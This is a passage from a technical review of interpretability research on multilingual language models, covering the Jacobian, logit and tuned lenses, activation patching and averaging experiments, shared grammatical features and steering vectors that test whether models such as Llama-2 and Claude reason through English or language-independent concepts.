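If $J_j$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The formula also resembles the tuned lens without $b_j$, but its matrix is computed differently. A tuned lens is fitted to predict the final state that usually follows a given state, including everything that later layers add. The Jacobian measures the effect that a small change in the given state would have on the final state.

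The formula also yields a direction for every word, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out. The normalisation multiplies each entry by a fixed factor, collected in a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$, and divides everything by a number that is the same for all tokens. That number doesn't affect the ranking, so a word $w$ ranks according to

$$d_j(w) \cdot h^{(j)}, \qquad \text{where } d_j(w) = J_j^{\top}\, \Gamma\, u_w.$$

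Researchers can add, remove or exchange such directions when they edit a hidden state.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a linear estimate of what the model will output on average from that point on. The estimate is inexact because the lens applies derivatives, which describe small changes, to a whole hidden state.

### What it finds that the other lenses miss

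After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a question about the colour of a planet, it shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the layers it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, which hides the intermediate step, "Mars".

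On the prompt about the opposite of 小, the Jacobian lens shows much the same sequence as the logit lens, from "opposite" to "big" to the Chinese answer. It also shows the word "Chinese". So, at least in this example, the English reading in the middle layers does not depend on the logit lens's assumption about coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt where they knew an intermediate word in advance. The Jacobian lens was the most reliable at ranking this word near the top on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was large on multilingual prompts and modest on two-step factual questions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they wanted a lens for intermediate steps.

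*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a smaller difference between the Jacobian lens and plain projection through the unembedding in another model, Minerva-7B. It used both methods to search for correct answers that the model represented internally but did not give. With a threshold of rank 10, the Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and plain projection found 21. In the other four, the correct answer was at rank 8 or 9 with the Jacobian lens and between 17 and 21 with plain projection, so a looser threshold would have removed the difference.

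The Jacobian lens comes closer than the others to showing what a model uses, since its matrix records effects on the output. On two-step questions, removing this lens's direction for the intermediate word changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. But the effects are averaged over many texts, so a word with a strong average effect may have none on a particular prompt, as happened with "Spanish" when Claude continued the Spanish passage.

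### Single tokens and other blind spots

The lens has one direction for each vocabulary entry, so it can't show a concept that needs several tokens. When Claude had to work out "photosynthesis" as an intermediate step, the lens showed "phot". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that a fragment like "photo" could also belong to "photoperiodism".

A lens restricted to single tokens can bias findings about latent language toward English. It would show an English word more readily than a Russian one, even if the hidden state were equally close to both, because Llama-2 usually splits Russian words into several tokens.

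Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words. For each word, they collected passages that stop just before it and averaged the hidden states at that point. This lens did show "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

The Jacobian lens also covers little of what is in a hidden state. At a typical position, about 25 of its directions are active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the states. In roughly the first third of the network, its readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails there. The lens probably does fail in some cases, since a variant that computes the derivatives slightly differently shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from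 layer 2, while the original shows it only from layer 14.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model answered an English message in Russian, and two methods gave different readings of its hidden states. One method, which trains models to describe hidden states in sentences, indicated that Claude took the user for a Russian from the start of the message. The other, the Jacobian lens, showed no specifically Russian tokens until the word "vodka", and nobody knows which reading was right.

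### Replications and objections

Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The researcher reports a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and accepts that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens, but is more cautious about the English readings. The unembedding rows for a word and its translation probably point in similar directions, and the English rows may be longer. Longer rows give more extreme logits, so the ten highest scores would include more English words even if the state were no closer to English.

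On balance, the reviewer still thinks Claude represents things in English by default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. Readings of the smaller Qwen3-8B fit that suspicion. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to count words for falsehood in that model, and its word list included 35 Chinese terms and 15 English ones because both languages appeared.

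The replication also found Chinese readings that may not mean the model was using Chinese. On ambiguous English sentences, Qwen3.6-27B's states decoded to Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Qwen's vocabulary has a single token for this phrase in Chinese, but the English phrase takes several. The lens could therefore show the idea only in Chinese even if the model represented it without using either language.

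An attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That is not surprising, since the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token in Claude. But in GPT-2 it also did worse on the following five tokens, where it should have an advantage because it averages over later positions. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 did not help.

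GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The test also did not look for intermediate concepts, which the Jacobian lens is meant to find. Still, the test suggests that the Jacobian lens's success on Claude and Qwen may not carry over to small models.

### What a lens plot can support

In the plot for Llama-2's translations into Chinese, "flower" rises in the middle layers and 花 replaces it near the end. The prompt contains no English, so the model must have worked out the meaning by the layer where "flower" appears, though it may have done so earlier in a form that the lens does not decode. At that layer, the unembedding also gives "flower" a higher score than 花. This would happen if the hidden state were really closer to English, but it might also happen because English tokens have longer rows in the unembedding matrix or because the vocabulary contains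 more whole English words.

Comparing models with the same lens is safer than interpreting one model's curve. If the logit lens shows less English in Apertus than in Llama-2, a fixed bias of the method can't explain the difference. But the two models have different vocabularies, so it helps to check with a probe that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. The temporary English phase that the mixture found in Aya-23 is valuable because the mixture is such a probe.

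Whether the model needs "flower" to arrive at 花 remains open with all of these probes, because none of them changes the hidden state.

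## Language-independent concept: the test of exchanging and averaging hidden states

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to study how Llama-2-7B translates single words. They moved hidden states between prompts with different concepts and target languages, then checked which concept the model expressed and in which language.

### Two ways to represent a book

They compared two hypotheses. The first is the sum of a concept part and a language part, written here for a concept $C$ in a language $\ell$:

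$$z_{C,\ell} \approx z_C + z_\ell$$

The concept part $z_C$ is the same in every language, and the language part $z_\ell$ is the same for every concept. Ideally the two are perpendicular, so that either can change without affecting the other. To translate "livre" into Chinese, the model would detect from the prompt that the answer should be in Chinese, identify the concept BOOK, and turn it into a Chinese word in the last layers.

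Under the rival hypothesis, concept and language are always entangled, so the model needs a separate mapping for each pair of languages. Ten languages would require 90 mappings, counting each direction separately. Under the first hypothesis, the model would need only ten ways of turning concepts into words.

Even an entangled model must represent the output language somewhere, because it has to apply the right mapping. Under both hypotheses, a researcher could therefore change the output language alone, so only a test of the concept can distinguish them.

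### Exchanging the last state

In the first experiment, the source prompt listed five German words with their Italian translations, followed by "Buch" (book) to be translated into Italian. The target prompt had the same format but went from French to Chinese, with "citron" (lemon) as the word to translate. Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the last position, the opening quotation mark, from the source prompt into the target prompt at one layer, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts.

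| Layer of the exchange | Likeliest answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target prompt) | Chinese (target prompt) |
| 12–16 | "limone" | lemon (target prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |
| 17–31 | "libro" | book (source prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so a state copied at layers 12 to 16 must already specify Italian as the output language but not yet contain the concept of a book. The later layers then take the concept from "citron" in the target prompt and express it in Italian. From layer 17 on, the copied state also contains the concept of a book. In this task, therefore, the output language reaches the last position before the concept does.

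To find out why the exchange has no effect in the first 12 layers, Dumas and colleagues took the last state from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages, which left no task to solve. Copying this state at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy either. When they replaced the quotation marks in that prompt with "@" signs, accuracy fell for the earliest layers but hardly at all for layers 5 to 11. At those layers, the state apparently only marks where an answer belongs, whichever character is there.

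Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B gave the same three answers, but the middle one was less pronounced. In these models, the layers that determine the language probably overlap more with those that determine the concept.

The table lacks one combination, the Chinese word for book (书). By the time the last state contains the concept of a book, it also contains the instruction to write in Italian, so this exchange cannot transfer the concept alone.

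### Exchanging the word to be translated

To get 书, Dumas and colleagues intervened at an earlier position. They cut the source prompt off after "Buch", took the state at the word's last token, and replaced the state at the last token of "citron" with it. Information about the concept seems to reach the final position over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, so they replaced the word's state at the chosen layer and all later ones.

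The most likely answer changed to 书 when the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. When it began later, the answer stayed 柠檬 because the final position already held the concept from "citron". Both answers were in Chinese because the replacement didn't change the Chinese examples in the target prompt.

One experiment changed only the language, and the other changed only the concept. The sum hypothesis predicts these results, but the rival hypothesis can also explain them. The replaced state might represent "book in German", and the model might then apply its mapping from German to Chinese.

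### Averaging over languages

Dumas and colleagues designed the third experiment to distinguish between the hypotheses. They took the state for the same concept from several source prompts, which asked for translations from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian or Korean. They then averaged these states and inserted the average at "citron", again at the chosen layer and all later ones.

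If each state is a sum with the same concept part, the average over $k$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the hidden states represent concept and language separately, averaging them across languages keeps the concept at full strength and blends the language parts into something that belongs to no single language. The model can still express the concept in Chinese. If the states are entangled, the concept can't be separated from the language, and the average is a mixture of "book in German", "book in Dutch" and so on, each at a fraction of its strength. The model has learned no mapping for such an input, so the probability of 书 ("book") should fall.

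The averaged state instead gave a higher probability of the correct Chinese word than the state from the German prompt alone. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, because the concept is common to all the languages while their individual errors cancel out. They found the same improvement in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B, and concluded that all these models use language-independent concept representations.

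### Writing a definition

A translation requires only one word, and the measure covered only the beginning of that word. Dumas and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model could describe an averaged concept in a full sentence. They gave it a list of words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". They replaced the state of the last word in the list with an averaged state for a different concept and let the model write the definition.

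Each definition's score was its similarity to the definitions in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Llama-2-7B's definitions in English, Chinese and French scored about as well when it was given hidden states as when it was given the word itself, and sometimes better. Averages over several languages did slightly better than states from a single language. It made little difference whether the states came from translation prompts or definition prompts, so the representation isn't specific to translation.

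None of the source prompts for the English definitions contained any English. The score is fairly coarse, though. It measures similarity of meaning, so a definition of a lime would probably score quite well as a definition of a lemon.

### Could averaging help for another reason?

An average of several vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, which could change how strongly it affects later layers. Qian and Scherrer rescaled their averaged states for this reason. The shorter length can't explain the result here, because the experiment overwrote the word's state at all later layers and Llama-2 rescales every state before attention uses it, so only the direction of the average mattered.

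Averaged states can also score well without containing the right content. When Qian and Scherrer inserted an average over many different sentences into Gemma-3-4B at a late layer, the English output scored 36.3 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.5 when they inserted the state from the correct sentence. A measure more sensitive to meaning showed no such advantage, so the average probably affected the wording more than the content. A general effect of this kind might have contributed to the improvement in Llama-2, but it cannot explain why the model answered with the word for book, since a state without that content could not have supplied it.

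To test whether averaging alone explained the benefit, Dumas and colleagues kept the languages fixed at German and Italian and averaged over five prompts with different example words. The probability of the Chinese answer did not rise. Averaging out the influence of particular examples is therefore not enough, and the benefit must come from using several languages.

The control does not show what the other languages contributed. Their variety may have helped, or Llama-2 may have represented the concept better from one of the other words than from the German one. Comparing the average with the best of its languages alone would distinguish these explanations. Chinese was also among the input languages, so for the target concept BOOK the average may have included a state computed from 书, the word the model was supposed to produce.

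Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap in *When Meanings Meet*. They repeated the averaging test at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, and excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. For translation from French to English, this left 42 pairs of source languages. They also required the whole word to be correct, not just its first token.

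For most language pairs, the averaged state still gave the right word at least as often as an ordinary translation prompt did, so the average did not need to include the output language. The evidence is slightly weaker for Chinese than for English or Russian, because Cantonese stayed in the average and shares much of its written vocabulary with Mandarin.

Körner and colleagues also tried states from a single pair of languages. States from prompts that merely copied an English word worked about as well as the average when the output was English. For Chinese and Russian output, the average was as good or better. States from the same pair of languages as the target prompt gave no improvement over ordinary translation and sometimes did worse. No inserted state gave better Chinese or Russian than ordinary translation from English. Much of the gain seems to come from replacing the model's poor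 representation of a word with a better representation of the same concept.

The individual answers support this. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" when the test expected "attorney". With the averaged state, it answered "attorney". The average excluded French because French was the input language, so the ambiguity was gone before the model chose a translation. The model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but gave the correct "tower" with the averaged state. In such cases, the higher score does not mean the model has become better at translating.

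This makes the improvement a weaker measure of translation ability, but it doesn't weaken the case for shared concepts, because the other languages can only correct "avocat" if the model can use their states to produce an English word. For the rarest words, however, EuroLLM made more mistakes with the averaged state than in ordinary translation from French or Spanish. Körner and colleagues suspect that the model represents rare concepts less consistently across languages.

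A more fundamental objection concerns the algebra. Averaging harms entangled states only if they interfere with one another. Suppose that the later layers read a state with a linear function $f$. Then

$$f\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(z_i)$$

Suppose the $z_i$ are unrelated vectors for "book in German", "book in Dutch" and so on, and the model has a mapping from each of these languages to Chinese. Each mapping would respond to its own language's vector in the average, and all of them would raise the probability of 书. The outcome would again look like a majority vote, even though the states shared no concept vector.

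Transformers are only partly linear. Attention copies content linearly once its weights are set, but the feed-forward networks are nonlinear. The averaging test is therefore stronger evidence against entangled representations that interfere with each other than against entangled representations in general. A shared concept remains the simpler explanation, because the alternative needs a separate mapping for every pair of languages, and all of these mappings must still work on a mixed input. A more direct check is to measure whether the states for one concept in different languages have a vector in common.

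### How well the sum fits

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured this in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta with a separate encoder that reads the source text. The test used 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. Mathewson wrote each state as

$$e_{C,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_C + \lambda_\ell + \varepsilon_{C,\ell}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of all states, $\mu_C$ is how far the concept's average lies from it, and $\lambda_\ell$ is the same for the language. The remainder $\varepsilon_{C,\ell}$ is whatever the sum of the other three fails to capture. The variation among the states divides up as follows:

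| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

If a concept had an unrelated vector in every language, those vectors would nearly cancel out when averaged over 135 languages, and the concept share would be below 1%. A share of 44.7% means a concept's states have a lot in common across languages. But the sum is only a rough description, because almost a third of the variation depends on the particular combination of concept and language.

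These figures also show why averaging can help. Averaging over five languages chosen at random keeps the concept part and reduces the variance of the other two parts to about a fifth. For words alone, the concept share would rise from 44.7% to

$$\frac{44.7}{44.7 + 25.7/5 + 29.6/5} \approx 80\%$$

Llama-2's proportions may be quite different. NLLB-200 was trained on translations, which directly encourages similar representations for equivalent words, and Mathewson measured the encoder's output rather than the middle layers of a model that generates text.

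Some of the remainder comes from ambiguous or rare words rather than from a language's own version of a concept. Mathewson measured how similar the states for each concept were across languages, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Night" reached 0.91 and "louse" only 0.12. Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for natural phenomena 0.72, compared with 0.54 for actions and 0.45 for pronouns and words like "this". Languages divide up the meanings of pronouns differently; some, for example, have two words for "we", depending on whether it includes the listener.

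This matters for the experiments on Llama-2 because Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 easily pictured things. Nouns for such things are probably the easiest case for a shared representation. Dumas and colleagues point to words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in most languages. Körner and colleagues used 398 concepts, including abstract ones like "culture" and "poverty", but these were also all nouns.

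The parts of the sum are also not always perpendicular. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the unembedding rows of translated words to compute directions for the differences between languages. They used eight Germanic and Romance languages and three models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. After a correction for correlations in the vocabulary, most directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions followed linguistic relationships. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. Adding a direction to a model's state shifted the scores of individual words but gave only limited control over the language of the generated text.

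A concept can overlap with a language as well. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such overlap predicts mistakes. They represented a fact, such as the capital of Spain, by the model's hidden state after an English prompt, and a language by the main directions in which hidden states vary on text in that language. They measured overlap as the average absolute cosine between the fact's state and those directions, using only facts the model knew in English.

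In Llama-3.2-3B, facts with a larger overlap were harder to recall in the other language, for every language tested. The overlap also predicted errors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, except for Chinese in Qwen, which may store such facts directly in Chinese. Lu and colleagues did not change the overlap, so they did not show that it causes the errors. Still, the result suggests that concept and language are more separate for some facts than for others.

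### Language before content, or after it?

In the "limone" experiment, the model encoded the output language before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues reported the opposite order for factual questions in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024). They studied XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, which write text from left to right like Llama-2, and mT5, which has a separate encoder. A factual prompt contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital of", and the model supplies the object, Paris. They copied the last state from an English prompt into another prompt and varied what the two prompts had in common.

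When both prompts were English, researchers might copy the hidden state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". For a range of middle layers, the answer was "Berlin". The copied state contained the relation "capital of" but not yet Paris, and the model applied the relation to Germany.

To find out when the output language is fixed, the researchers copied the hidden state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). When they did this in the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered "París", the Spanish spelling. The English state had supplied the relation "capital", but the Spanish prompt still determined the language of the answer.

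In slightly later layers, the English state also supplied the language. Copying it into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") made the models answer with the English name of Berlin. They seldom gave the Spanish name of Paris, which would have meant that the object arrived before the language. The order in XGLM and EuroLLM was therefore relation, language, object. In mT5, relation and language arrived at about the same layers, and Fierro and colleagues could not separate them.

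The two results conflict only if the relation in a factual question corresponds to the concept in a translation. The relation corresponds more closely to the task of translating. Both prompts in Dumas and colleagues' experiment shared that task, so exchanging states between them could not show when it reached the last position. The concept corresponds more closely to the object in a factual question, and both the concept and the object arrived after the language. A single sequence of task, language and answer would fit both results, but the studies tested different models, and XGLM and EuroLLM were trained on a more balanced mix of languages than Llama-2. Qian and Scherrer's later map of sentence translation also showed a push towards English one layer before the content.

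Fierro and colleagues' results also support shared concepts in a task other than translation. Given a state built from an English question, the model could retrieve the right fact about a subject named in Spanish. In some languages, the English state raised the probability of the correct answer above its normal level, so, as with "avocat", a representation from another language was more useful to the model than the original one.

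Whole sentences are harder to test because their meaning isn't held at one position. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that matter for translating sentences. They spoiled the examples in some prompts by using correct translations in a mixture of languages, and in others by using unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored one head at a time to its normal average output and measured how much this helped.

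Mostly different heads repaired the two kinds of damage. In Gemma-3-12B, only 13% of the heads that ranked in the top 5% for either kind of repair did so for both. The averaged outputs of the heads that repaired the link in meaning also worked for other pairs of languages, with little loss in quality. But these outputs were averaged over many different sentences, so they cannot contain the meaning of any one sentence. They convey the instruction to preserve the meaning, which resembles Fierro and colleagues' relation more than a concept like BOOK.

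## Causal use: whether shared features and the English words read inside the model do any work

Exchanging a whole hidden state changes everything in it at once, so when the model then writes 书 ("book") instead of 柠檬 ("lemon"), the experiment does not show which part of the state was responsible. Researchers have therefore also edited smaller parts, such as a single feature or the direction for one word, and looked at what the model writes. The edits are needed because a part can be active in many languages without affecting the output in any of them.

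### Grammatical features common to many languages

Languages share grammatical categories as well as concepts. French, Turkish and Russian all distinguish singular from plural, though with different endings. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent such categories in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and in Aya-23-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from each model's middle layer. They also used sentences from 23 languages to train a linear probe for each combination of language and category, such as number in French or tense in Russian.

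Next they estimated how much each feature contributed to a probe's decision. If $m$ is the probe's score and $a$ is the feature's activation, then

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{other}} - a)$$

where $a_{\text{other}}$ is the activation on a similar sentence that calls for the opposite decision, for example a plural sentence instead of a singular one. For each probe they kept the 32 features with the largest effect. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

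They then removed the features that ranked highly in at least two languages and tested the probes again. Average accuracy in Llama-3 fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%. A fairly small set of very widely shared features therefore accounts for most of what the probes detect.

However, the model may not rely on the same features as the probes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. Their translation experiment is better evidence that the model uses shared features. They had Llama-3 translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one shared feature to a multiple of its highest observed value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely changed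 anything else about the grammar. For some categories, changing one feature was often not enough.

Editing the same plural feature could make the model produce plural verbs in several languages, as one would expect if the model uses a shared representation of number. But the edit needed values outside the normal range, which Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune for each language and category. When the values were too extreme, the model sometimes repeated one token indefinitely.

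Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided extreme values by exchanging only values that the model had produced itself. For a pair of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", they searched for a direction $a$ of length 1 that makes the following edit turn "is" into "are":

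$$h_{\text{man}} \leftarrow h_{\text{man}} + (a \cdot h_{\text{men}} - a \cdot h_{\text{man}})\, a$$

The edit replaces the first state's value along $a$ with the second state's and leaves everything perpendicular to $a$ unchanged. They then applied the direction learned in English to states from pairs of Italian sentences.

They did this for verb agreement, the gender of pronouns and one type of embedded question, in 15 languages and four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. The directions worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied a direction to a different grammatical construction. This means the models do use shared directions for grammar. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax, so those languages share more.

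### Features that recur without doing much

Features that recur across languages are much easier to find than features that affect the model's output. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma-2-2B for features that start a translation. They searched in four settings, varying the languages of the instruction, the source text and the translation, and found 22 features that appeared in all four. One setting, Chinese to Japanese with a Chinese instruction, contained no English.

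They then doubled each feature or removed it by setting it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, a trained measure of translation quality. A feature that starts a translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. Only one of the 22 did both in every setting. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The other features had effects that were small, that changed sign between settings, or both.

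The search in Gemma-3-4B also found 22 recurring features, and again only one passed the test. Another was clearly important, since removing it lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it lowered the score too, which should not happen with a switch for translation.

The two features that passed kept working in nearly all of the 23 language combinations that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Gemma apparently starts translating from Chinese into Japanese in much the same way as from English into Chinese. But only one feature in 22 was effective, so a high overlap between languages is weak evidence that the model's processing is shared.

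The parts of a model that matter for translation may not be specific to translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the attention heads with the largest effect on translation also lowered performance on grammaticality judgements and multiple-choice questions, tasks that involve only one language. Removing random heads from the same layers did less harm. This is consistent with a model that translates using the components it uses for language in general, in which case a shared concept representation would be useful for far more than translation.

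### One antonym, three separate edits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the full computation Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, used to answer when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a transcoder of 30 million features, traced which features influenced one another and the answer, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

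The main steps were the same in all three languages. Features for smallness and for antonyms activated features for largeness. These, together with features that tracked the language of the prompt, activated features for the right word in that language. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three.

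The diagrams describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them by editing Claude itself:

| What they changed | Where | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | middle layers, last position | antonym features replaced with synonym features | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | early features on the word "small" | features for size replaced with features for heat | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
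| Language | first few layers, last position | features that detect one language replaced with those for another | the antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked on the French and Chinese prompts. If the model stored the operation separately for each language, the English synonym features should have had little effect in Chinese. Patching in Llama-2 had already changed the concept separately from the output language, and the experiments in Claude showed that the operation could also be changed independently.

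The synonym features needed six times their usual strength, far from normal use. They began to work at about four times their usual strength in all three languages, so the French and Chinese computations were about as sensitive to them as the English one. When they took over, the features for largeness weakened and earlier features did not change, as expected from the diagrams.

The account is incomplete because the antonym features affect those for largeness partly by changing which positions the model attends to, and the tracing method does not explain attention. Lindsey and colleagues also got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this example is one of those successes.

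To see whether the pattern was more general, they compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Given the result with Gemma, this should count as evidence that the features recur across languages rather than that the model uses them.

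### Vectors taken from words

These features aren't tied to particular words, but the lenses show particular words, and in many models these are English. As with "flower" in Llama-2, this could mean either that the model computes in English or that the English word is only the nearest label for a concept that belongs to no language.

Both readings predict that pushing the model's state along the vector for an English word will have some effect, because a vector that labels the state well must resemble it. They differ on whether English vectors should work better than vectors from other languages, and on how much should remain after a researcher removes the English vector.

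In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues compared vectors from different languages. They subtracted Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" or with 好 and 坏. The average sentiment of the continuations shifted as follows:

| Text | Intended shift | Vector from the same language | Vector from English |
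|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | more negative | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Spanish | more positive | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| Chinese | more negative | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| Chinese | more positive | −0.025 | +0.001 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that English vectors work about as well as vectors in the language of the text. The English vectors always shifted the sentiment in the intended direction, while the Chinese ones sometimes did not. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.02 to 0.04, larger than any of the English shifts. The experiment showed no clear advantage for either language and was probably too noisy to detect a moderate one.

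Their experiment with computer code had a larger effect. In Python, "range(5)" counts up to a given end, while "range(0, 5)" also states the start. Wu and colleagues took 159 calls of the first kind and added a multiple of

$$u_{\text{start}} - u_{\text{end}}$$

to Llama-2's hidden state at the opening parenthesis in layer 17. These are the unembedding rows for the English words "start" and "end". At the best strength, 67% of the calls changed to the form with two arguments. Adding the row for "start" directly raises the logit of "start", but the model wrote "0". Later layers must therefore have used the vector as information about what belongs in that place.

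They did something similar with images in Chameleon, a model that reads both images and text. They replaced the states for a patch of one colour with the difference between the rows for two colour words. In the best layers, the model then named the new colour in over 80% of cases and still correctly named the untouched colour next to it.

So the word vectors Wu and colleagues used can affect the model's output even when the input contains no words. This fits both readings, since a model would behave this way whether it turned pictures into English words or represented the colour itself in a form close to the English word.

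### Do English vectors steer best?

Schut and colleagues found a clearer difference between languages. They built a set of 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, with ten example sentences for each word and ten prompts that could lead to it or to something else. From the sentences they computed a vector for each topic, such as animals. A separate vector steered the model toward writing in the desired language. They counted an attempt as a success if the sentence contained the target word and was still coherent.

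In all four models, English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from all languages should do equally well. They conclude that the models choose meaningful words in a space centred on English.

The argument assumes that the vectors are equally good estimates of the concept, which they probably are not. In the word lists, 55 of 75 English words are single tokens for Llama-3.1, compared with 17 of 64 German ones, and the model has also seen far more English. The average over ten English sentences may therefore contain less noise. EuroLLM had a similar problem with the French "avocat". English vectors would then have an advantage even in a neutral concept space, because they would represent each concept most accurately.

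When it succeeded, an English vector for "animal" led the model to write a Dutch or French word for an animal. The model could therefore express in another language whatever part of the vector caused this.

English is not the best source of steering vectors for every model and language. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested mixed-language vectors in 11 languages. In Gemma-3, vectors pooled over several languages helped with languages that have little training text, such as Hausa and Sundanese, and reduced performance very little in the larger languages. In Llama-3.2, pooling helped with Icelandic and Estonian, where the English vector was a poor match, but it was not enough for Javanese or Sundanese. The gains are evidence against the idea that the models compute in English, because mixing in other languages should then only dilute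 the vector.

Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states for the same fact in two languages, for example Dutch and English prompts about the capital of Canada:

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

If each state is the sum of a fact and a language, mixing the states for the same fact in two languages changes only the language. Accuracy on the mixed states was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. This supports a shared representation of the fact, though the reservation about averaging applies here too. When English and German were mixed, Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to answer in English. That may be a bias toward English output, which a model can have without computing in English.

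Schut and colleagues suggest that a model might hold several representations of a concept and use only some of them when it writes. They also suggest that the model might handle single-word tasks and open-ended writing differently. Either could explain part of their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues.

### Exchanging "big" for "long"

Gurnee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an English word inside the model affects its answer in another language. Claude answers 大 ("big") to the Chinese prompt about the opposite of 小 ("small"). When they replaced the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers with "long" and "longer", Claude answered 长 ("long").

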